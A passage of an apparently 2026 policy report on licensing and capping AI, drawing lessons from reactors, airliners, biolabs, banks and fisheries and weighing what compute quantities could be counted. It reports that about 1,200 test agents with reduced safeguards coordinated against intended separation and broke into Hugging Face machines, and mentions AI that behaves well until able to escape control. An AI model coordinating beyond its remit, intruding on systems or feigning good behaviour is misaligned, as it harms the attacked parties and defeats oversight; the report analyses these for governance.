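| Japanese utilities, highest estimates | 1 in 100,000 | 240 years |
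| Japanese utilities, lowest estimates | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,400 years |

Supporters of the utilities' method can fairly say that the historical record includes old designs, such as Chernobyl's, and that owners have improved their plants after every accident. But the method covers only the failures somebody thought of and judged correctly. Fukushima's owner, for example, had built its defences for a much smaller wave than the one that struck. The true accident rate for today's fleet probably lies between the historical record and the utilities' estimates, a range too wide to show whether total risk is acceptable.

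The total has stayed this low partly because countries cut back on building reactors. The world has roughly as many as it had in 1990. Nearly half of those in the IAEA's table are between 36 and 46 years old, and only 52 are under ten. High costs and public opposition slowed construction much more than any safety standard did. If the fleet tripled and each reactor only just met the benchmark, the expected interval between accidents would fall to eight years without any owner breaking a rule.

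### Airliners: the rate fell faster than traffic grew

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that each fault that could destroy it is extremely unlikely, usually with a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this standard from the accident record. Airliners had a serious accident about once every million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, so its system faults could cause at most one accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic faults, and divided the allowance equally among them.

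Aviation regulators divided their accident allowance much as the ITU divided its interference limit among 3.5 satellite systems, except that the allowance was for one aircraft, not for the whole fleet. If airliners fly 50 million hours in a year, an allowance of one accident per ten million hours permits five accidents caused by system faults, and if they fly 100 million hours, it permits ten.

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, worried about this kind of growth. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate of American airlines at about 0.3 per million departures. The rate had dropped steeply between 1950 and 1970 and then stayed flat for two decades. Sixty new airlines had started since 1992, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected more than 800 million passengers in 2007, three times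 as many as in 1980. Boeing projected that if the worldwide rate did not improve, an airliner would crash almost every week by 2015.

The commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, but did not propose limiting the number of airlines or flights. The United States had averaged six fatal commercial accidents a year between 1994 and 1996. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later calculated that if the accident rate stayed constant, growth in air traffic would raise the number to nine a year by 2007.

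By then the rate of fatal crashes had fallen by about 65%, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported. This was short of the commission's goal of 80% but more than enough to offset the growth in flying. A cut of that size would lower GAO's forecast for 2007 from nine fatal accidents to about three.

Several changes helped. New warning systems compared an aircraft's position with a database of mountains and buildings and alerted pilots to a possible collision. Airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to decide which improvements to make first. Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges* traces the team's formation to alarm over 16 fatal accidents that killed 800 people in fiscal years 1994 to 1996.

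As crashes became too rare for investigators to learn enough from them, airlines also began analysing recordings from ordinary flights to find cases that had come close to trouble. Pilots and air traffic controllers could already report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security thought this kind of self-monitoring was essential, because inspectors could not check such a large industry in person. It praised Boeing for agreeing to modify the rudders of hundreds of 737s before the government could finish a rule requiring it.

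Boeing's forecast of almost weekly crashes did not come true. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights worldwide in 2024. Researchers at MIT estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39, but passenger numbers grew by far less, so fewer people died each year.

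The system has still missed serious dangers. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification even though a single faulty sensor could cause its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Every 737 MAX shared the flaw, but regulators could ground them all until Boeing fixed it. Nobody could withdraw every copy of an AI model whose weights people had already downloaded.

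Collecting reports also does not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the first major crash of a US passenger airline for almost 16 years. Investigators then found that the FAA already had data showing more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years.

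### Laboratories: nobody adds up the risk

Laboratories that study dangerous germs use four levels of containment. At biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), researchers handle germs that can spread through the air and kill, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax. Level 4 is for germs such as Ebola, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment.

The United States built many more of these laboratories after somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. The government began spending about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research. In 2008 the FBI alleged that the attacker had been a scientist at one of the army's high-containment laboratories, so the response to the attacks may have added more laboratories of the kind they came from.

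GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) describes a licensing system in which any institution that wants to keep germs or toxins from an official list must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the institution and everyone who will have access. The institution must write plans for security, safety and emergencies, and inspectors visit before it gets its first certificate. The certificate covers one site for up to three years. Officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it, and an institution can be fined up to $500,000 per violation. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions for possible penalties, and 13 of them had been fined a total of almost $2 million.

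Officials could therefore reject an unsafe laboratory, but several agencies paid for new ones and none of them had the job of deciding how many the country needed. GAO's figures for the CDC's part of the system show how quickly the number rose:

| Year | Institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | BSL-3 laboratories | People with approved access to listed agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 150 | 415 | 8,335 |
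| 2005 | 210 | 782 | 9,603 |
| 2006 | 237 | 1,086 | 10,134 |
| 2007 | 238 | 1,176 | 10,473 |
| 2008 | 242 | 1,362 | 10,365 |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the number of people with access rose by only 24%. Exposure therefore grew much faster if the danger comes mainly from buildings, with their pipes, filters and power supplies, than if it comes mainly from people making mistakes or stealing germs. The count of laboratories is rough, because an institution could call one room or a whole suite a laboratory, and some may have registered rooms they already had. The register does not cover BSL-3 laboratories that keep no listed germs, and GAO found that nobody knew how many of those existed.

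GAO asked the president's national security adviser to name one body to determine how many laboratories the country needed and what risk they posed together. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that the adviser's staff had refused, and argued that adding laboratories "necessarily increases the aggregate national risk". The White House science office disputed that either the number of laboratories or the risk had grown. GAO replied that its conclusion followed from probability theory. No laboratory has zero risk, so each one adds to the chance of an accident somewhere, even if every laboratory is as safe as before.

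If each laboratory had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting a germ escape each year, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 34% with 415 laboratories and 74% with 1,362. Each of the 1,362 laboratories would have to become more than three times as safe to bring the chance back to 34%.

GAO is right that a new laboratory raises the total risk if the other laboratories stay the same and the new one does extra work. But a modern laboratory may take over work from an older, leakier one, and the total could then fall. The vaccines these laboratories help develop may also save more people than accidents kill. GAO did not say how large the increase was, and neither side could settle the matter because nobody was responsible for measuring the total risk.

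That is still true. GAO closed its 2009 recommendation without the government having carried it out. 

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) finds that no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety beyond the rules for listed agents. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) notes that the main safety manual American laboratories use is only advisory. A national assessment would also miss much of the world's risk, since 19 countries and Taiwan now have biosafety level 4 laboratories and four more are planning or building them.

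Several proposals address this gap. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, calls for a regulator independent of any department that pays for or conducts the research. The *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Catherine Cortez Masto and Jim Banks, would require the national security adviser to name one federal body to assess the combined risk, much as GAO asked 17 years ago. But that body could only report and recommend, so it could not refuse a laboratory because there were already enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* raises a stronger option, which is for Congress to bar new construction until someone has assessed the country's needs.

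The government has been more willing to ban one kind of work than to count laboratories. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a policy released in July bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make a germ more harmful or help it spread. This sets a limit of zero on such research with federal funding, as a ban on superintelligence would on superintelligence projects. Reviewers decide case by case which borderline projects the ban covers, and all other research can still grow.

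### Banks: safe one by one, unsafe together

A bank needs a charter, a kind of licence, before it can take deposits. It must also hold enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, capital had to equal at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

The 8% capital rule made sense for one bank at a time. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of capital, and then loses $2. It now has $98 of loans and $6 of capital, or 6.1%. If it cannot raise more money from shareholders, it has to sell $23 of loans to get back to 8%. One bank can usually find buyers. But if every bank has made the same losses, obeying the rule forces them all to sell at once, which lowers prices, causes further losses for everybody and makes the crisis worse.

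In 2008, many banks lost money together because they had bought investments that depended on American house prices. They stopped trusting one another and cut their lending. Twenty-five American banks failed that year and 140 the next, even though Congress had authorised $700 billion for rescues. Some of the most dangerous firms, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were outside the banking rules. The number of American banks had roughly halved since the mid-1980s, but those that remained had taken on larger and more similar risks, so the trouble did not come from issuing too many licences.

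Regulators then added rules aimed at risks to the whole financial system. In the United States, a council of regulators watches for dangers that build up across the financial industry, including at firms that are not banks. The Federal Reserve tests the largest banks against the same hypothetical recession, which makes shared weaknesses easier to spot. The biggest banks must hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. Under the revised Basel rules, a country's regulators can require all banks to hold up to 2.5 percentage points more capital when lending is growing dangerously fast.

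The bank capital rule is a useful precedent for tightening AI safety standards as the number of models grows, because each bank's requirement depends on what all banks are doing together. But the rule makes lending more expensive without fixing a maximum, so total lending can still grow.

Britain went further with one kind of loan. From 2014 it limited mortgages of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income to 15% of each large lender's new mortgages. In July 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee decided to let individual lenders exceed that share as long as the market as a whole stayed around 15%. This market-wide limit still applied to the share of lending, not the amount.

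There has been no collapse on the scale of 2008 since these reforms, but Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023. The government guaranteed all their deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared that runs would spread to other banks. A few years earlier, the United States had loosened some of the post-2008 rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size.

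### When a falling rate can keep the total down

Aviation is the best case for licensing without a cap, but its record depended partly on traffic growing slowly enough for safety to catch up. A 65% fall in ten years is about 10% a year, and the commission's more ambitious goal required only 15% a year. AI would need a fall of about 75% a year if exposure grows as fast as total AI computing.

Airlines could also see whether they were improving. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an accident rate is below one in *N* takes about 3*N* trials without an accident, because at a rate of exactly one in *N* there would be only a 5% chance of that many trials without one. Airlines would need about ten million departures without a fatal accident, or roughly a year of American flying, to show that their fatal accident rate was below 0.3 per million departures. Confirming the NRC's benchmark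 for reactors would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which is 50% more reactor-years than the world has accumulated since the 1950s.

AI companies would face a similar problem with the 1% monthly risk of a takeover in the AI Futures Project's example. Three companies would have to operate for more than eight years without a disaster to show that the risk was that low, and their models would have changed many times by then.

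When accidents are rare, people can learn from near misses, but only from those that resemble the disaster they want to prevent. Almost hitting a mountain reveals the same danger as crashing into it. When AI agents break into other companies' systems, developers may learn a good deal about preventing larger break-ins, and a licence that required companies to share reports of such incidents could work much as aviation's reporting system does. It is less clear that these incidents would show how a far more capable system might escape control, since such a system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

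Finally, enough people, companies and regulators remained after each accident or financial crisis to learn from it. Even Chernobyl and the 2008 crisis led to better reactors and tougher banking rules. AI companies can probably learn in the same way from fraud, most cyberattacks and many ordinary malfunctions, and licensing each model could hold down total risk if safety improved quickly enough. They would not have that chance after a permanent loss of control, the harm that Scher's group fears most.

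## Why models and compute differ from fish and other rival goods

A fisheries inspector can weigh a boat's catch, and once one captain has landed a fish, no other captain can. The chips that companies use to train and run AI models are also physical goods, which somebody has to make, ship and install. But a finished model is a computer file, and the methods for training it are ideas. Anyone designing a quota for AI has to decide which of these to count, and some are almost impossible to ration.

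### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. A sandwich is both, while a radio broadcast is neither, because an extra listener takes nothing from the rest and the station can't easily shut out anyone with a receiver.

| | Owners can keep others out | Owners cannot easily keep others out |
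| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival | Private goods: chips, chip-hours | Common resources: fish in the open sea |
| Non-rival | Club goods: weights on a company's own servers, secret algorithms, outputs that only customers see | Public goods: released or stolen weights, published algorithms, outputs that anyone can copy |

Chips are the simplest case. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and an hour used to train one model can't be used to train another. Its owner can also refuse to sell or rent it.

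Model weights are non-rival, because copying a model onto a second server leaves the first copy working as well as before. A company can still exclude people by keeping the file private and charging for access, as a streaming service does with films. Algorithms, meaning methods of training or running models, are also non-rival, and a company can exclude others from using them for as long as it keeps them secret. Generating an output takes chip time, which is rival, but any number of people can then read the output or train a model on it.

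Goods can move from one box of the table to another. Fishing quotas moved fish towards the private box by giving each boat a share that others could not take. AI models tend to move the other way. A secret model becomes a public good when somebody publishes its weights, and nobody can make it secret again.

Overfishing also hurts the people who fish, because it leaves fewer fish to breed. Nobody can use up a model, and much of the harm from too much AI activity falls on outsiders, such as the owners of attacked computers, so developers would get no warning to stop from a shortage.

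### One licence can cover any number of copies

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. If each copy needed eight chips, the 100,000 chips that trained a model could run 12,500 copies of it. A salmon licence covers one boat, but a model licence covers as many copies as the company can find chips to run, unless the regulator adds a condition about copies.

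The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many copies of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, and it intended the AI agents in the test to work separately. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 of them instead communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

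*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data, products or services. Its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August alongside an independent investigation by METR.

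Most of the activity in the break-in came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. US officials had lifted their restrictions on GPT-5.6 three days before the break-in began. But the research model had no customers, so neither a review like theirs nor a release licence would have covered it.

A development licence could cover internal copies, but it would have to set conditions for the tests as well as for the model. OpenAI fairly pointed out that the test conditions did not reflect its normal operations. But it had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and most licensing proposals would require companies to find this out. Licensing might therefore lead to more tests of this kind. A regulator could require every licensee to adopt OpenAI's remedies, which include tighter network restrictions,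 better isolated test environments and more monitoring. It could also limit how many agents a company runs in one test. As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, a regulator who tested one agent alone would have learned little about what 1,200 would do together.

### Released, distilled and stolen models

Even if a regulator controlled every copy that licensed companies ran, the models' abilities would still spread to other people.

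The most open route is for a developer to publish the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly sold closed model first matching the open model's score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

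By this measure, a licence that kept a new ability inside a few approved companies would do so for about three months. An American licence would not have applied to Moonshot at all. Other estimates give licensing more time:

| Estimate | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla, in a September report | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
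| A forecast after new US chip rules | Up to 9 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and uses METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British figure and adds that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The nine-month forecast appears in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which predicts that Chinese developers will be hurt by losing access to rented chips and to other companies' outputs.

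All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between open models and the best existing models is longer than measured. General scores may also hide differences in the abilities that matter most for safety. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 came close to leading Western models on popular tests, but its hacking abilities were far behind theirs in an independent British test.

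Having a model's weights is also not enough to run it. Kimi K3 is a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla's report describes such models as open, but not runnable by most of the people who have them. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. So although nobody can restrict the file of a public model, a shortage of chips still restricts who can use the model and how many copies they can run.

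A developer that keeps its weights secret still sells the model's outputs, which are all that another company needs for distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven abilities might be a sign of distillation, since a model trained this way could learn to do well on common tasks without acquiring everything the original can do. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

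Distillation is easier to obstruct than copying of released weights. Companies can refuse suspicious customers and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. Licences could require every company to use them. But a company that sells answers to millions of people can't stop every customer from keeping those answers, so these defences will slow distillation more than prevent it.

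Thieves can copy a model's weights without the developer's cooperation. A one-terabyte file, about the size of the leading open models' weights, takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Barnett adds that training creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save versions along the way. A company's own staff could take a copy more easily than outsiders could.

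When poachers empty a fishing ground, the fish are gone, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and the owner may never find out. For the same reason, a government that ordered a company to delete a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. Barnett considers this problem unsolved and argues that preventing the training of such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

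### The same ability for less compute

People who cannot get hold of a model may still be able to build one like it, because training to a given standard gets cheaper all the time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this changes who can do what. In their model, the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on training is

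*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

The inner function, *f*ₕ, gives the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance a developer can get from that many operations. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. The cost of training a program to label a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

These improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, so the richest developers move ahead too (the performance effect). Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the leading company trains with 10²⁷ operations while a start-up can afford only 10²⁵. The start-up will match the leader's present model in a little over four years. By then, if the leader still uses 10²⁷ operations,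 its newest model will be as good as one that would take 10²⁹ today.

In practice the leaders have also been spending more. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders gain as much annually as they would from about fifteen times the compute with unchanged algorithms.

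A new danger would therefore usually appear first in a model from one of a few large companies, and later in models from smaller companies. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the large companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The delay helps defenders, except where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. A lead also loses its value if extra performance stops making a difference. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one offers little advantage. Similarly, if a model needs only a certain level of skill to help somebody make a weapon, the followers' models could become as dangerous as the leaders'.

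Researchers disagree about how quickly efficiency is improving. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly two to six a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. The table shows how long it would take before a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained with 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

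| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues, lowest | 2 times | 3.3 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| Bengio and colleagues, highest | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. MIRI's estimate tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute. That model may have benefited from methods the leaders published or from training on their outputs, so the estimate may reflect distillation as well as better algorithms. It also depends on the researcher's subjective weighting of different levels of ability. But the combined figure may be the relevant one for a regulator, because help from other developers' work doesn't make a dangerous model any less dangerous.

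### Would a cap on compute stop new algorithms?

Developers need compute to invent better algorithms because they have to test them. A cap on research compute might therefore slow the improvements that weaken every other compute rule. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 pre-training advances used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett looked up the paper that introduced each advance and estimated how many operations its experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have stayed under various caps.

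About half of the 36 advances would have been possible if nobody could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half would also have been possible if each team could use only eight H100 chips, which is half the number that Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let people keep outside monitored sites. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that almost all of today's language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips, a 25,000th of the treaty's ceiling on a single training run. Nine of the advances used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of those nine needed a lot of hardware, but only briefly.

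These counts are rough. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many ideas need larger trials before a company can rely on them, so the actual compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The list also leaves out secret methods from the leading American companies and everything after pre-training.

A cap may slow research more in future than it would have in the past. Excluding advances that took a negligible number of operations, the number behind a typical advance on the list grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median advance in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Those amounts are a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

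Barnett's count also treats every advance as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes, the move from an older design called the LSTM to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large models much more than small ones. According to *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, the two changes account for 91% of the total efficiency gain when extrapolated to the compute of 2025 frontier models.

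Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how growing compute can make algorithms appear to improve steadily. Suppose a new algorithm is slightly better than the old one for a small model and a hundred times more efficient for a very large one. As companies build larger models every year, the measured gain keeps growing, which can look like a series of new discoveries. If compute stopped growing, most of that growth would stop too.

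The two studies are compatible because researchers under a strict cap could still have invented the transformer, but would have gained much less from it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers some further support, although it relies on a theoretical model. It predicts that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. A compute cap would therefore probably slow progress by more than Barnett's count implies, but it would not stop people from finding new methods or erase their knowledge of existing ones.

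### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Controlling chips is easier than controlling weights or algorithms because chips are rival. A company that cannot get enough chips cannot train a frontier model, even if it has read every paper and downloaded every open model. A few factories make almost all advanced chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments can trace chips and audit their use, though neither is simple.

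A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this control from owning chips to using them. American export rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to close this route.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the rule works. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant compute" to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that export law uses for a chip's computing power. The rule adds together data centres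 that work as a linked whole, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The newsletter ChinaTalk calculates that the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's total AI compute and a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. These figures come from a model that ChinaTalk describes as illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. It expects each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops to set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back by roughly half a year. Chinese companies' models might be delayed less, because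 the companies could still use distillation or stolen weights, but they would need chips to run those models for many customers.

The rule leaves out a good deal:

- Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to close this gap.
- No licence is necessary if the chips only run commercial recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on apps such as TikTok. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the rented capacity is, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Officials will have to check what those chips do.
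- Chinese companies can conceal their involvement by renting through an intermediary.
- The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to China as a whole.

Chinese companies would need about 1,600 unlinked sites to replace 1.2 million H100s without exceeding the threshold at any site. Training a frontier model this way would be impractical, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips. With 64 chips for each copy, as in Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, a site just below the threshold could run 11 copies.

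Officials review each application separately, so the rule does not cap the total. They have not said what they will consider, and they could keep the total down by refusing most applications or let it grow by approving them. Their legal power is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access.

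The same rule formally abolished the export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration announced four months later it would not enforce. Apart from special orders, such as the letters about Mythos and Fable, American export controls now restrict access to chips much more than access to weights.

### What a quota could cover

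| Quantity | Can officials count it? | Can they withhold it? | Could it carry a quota? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Mostly, while few companies make them | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours in large data centres | Yes, with the operators' records | Yes | Yes, if the limit tightens over time |
| Running copies of a closed model | Only with the developer's help | Yes, through the developer | Yes, for licensed companies |
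| Outputs of a closed model | At the point of sale | Not after somebody has copied them | Only on sales |
| Copies of released or stolen weights | No | No | No |
| Algorithms | No | Only until somebody publishes or leaks them | No |

Chip-hours are the best candidate for a limit, because limiting them would restrict the number of running copies as well as training. It would also restrict how long models can spend on a problem, and some models get better results when they spend longer.

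But a chip-hour is more like a day at sea than a fish, because it measures effort, and the same effort keeps producing more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributes about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms. At that rate, the useful work from a fixed number of chip-hours doubles in less than eight months, and officials would have to cut the quota by two thirds every year to keep that work constant.

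Companies would have little reason to accept such cuts. A low fishing limit benefits boat owners when the stock recovers, but a chip-hour that nobody uses today is lost. AI companies might still welcome a tight limit if it raised their prices or if they feared their competitors' models.

A chip-hour quota is suited to limiting harms that require a great deal of computing, such as building a much more capable model or running a swarm of thousands of agents. It would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one copy of a small open model. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which anyone can download, fits on a single chip.

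## Can a total be measured and enforced?

To enforce a quota on chip-hours, officials would have to know how many each company uses and what it uses them for. They could also limit something other than chip-hours. Proposals made by the end of 2026 include six main candidates for what to limit.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | How closely it tracks danger | How it drifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
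| Training operations | The developer | Fairly well in 2023, less well now | The same number buys a better model every year |
| Chip stock | Chip makers, owners and outside researchers | Loosely, since it covers harmless uses too | The same chips do more useful work every year |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Auditors inside the company | Well for fast progress, badly for misuse | A fixed share grows with the company's chips |
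| Capability index | Anyone with access to the model | Well for general ability, less well for particular dangers | Old tests become too easy and testers replace them |
| Perplexity | The developer, on an agreed text | Only for ability that comes from pre-training | Small gains may come to matter more |
| Assessed risk | Outside experts with full access | Directly, if the experts are right | Experts change their minds, and so do their methods |

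### Six things to count

Current law mostly counts training operations. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step, so two models with the same operation count can differ widely in capability. Officials also depend on developers for these counts, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

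Outsiders can count chips more easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to an owner. A limit on the total number of chips would restrain both research and fraud, but it would not distinguish chips used to answer customers' questions from chips used to train the next model. A cap on each company's share of compute for capabilities research separates the two uses, but officials would still need the chip count to turn shares into a total.

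A capability index combines many test results into one number, so it picks up progress that a count of operations misses. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. But tests go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* warns against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular period. A legal limit of, say, 160 points might therefore mean something different after testers replaced half the questions.

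Perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, doesn't depend on test questions. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers get most of a model's intelligence by training it to predict, and then use other techniques to draw that intelligence out. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began to produce groundbreaking results once the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

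The scores are hard to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total "surprise" of 90, one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90 and one that splits it into 120 scores 0.75. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and way of splitting it. Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggested that others could measure surprise per byte instead.

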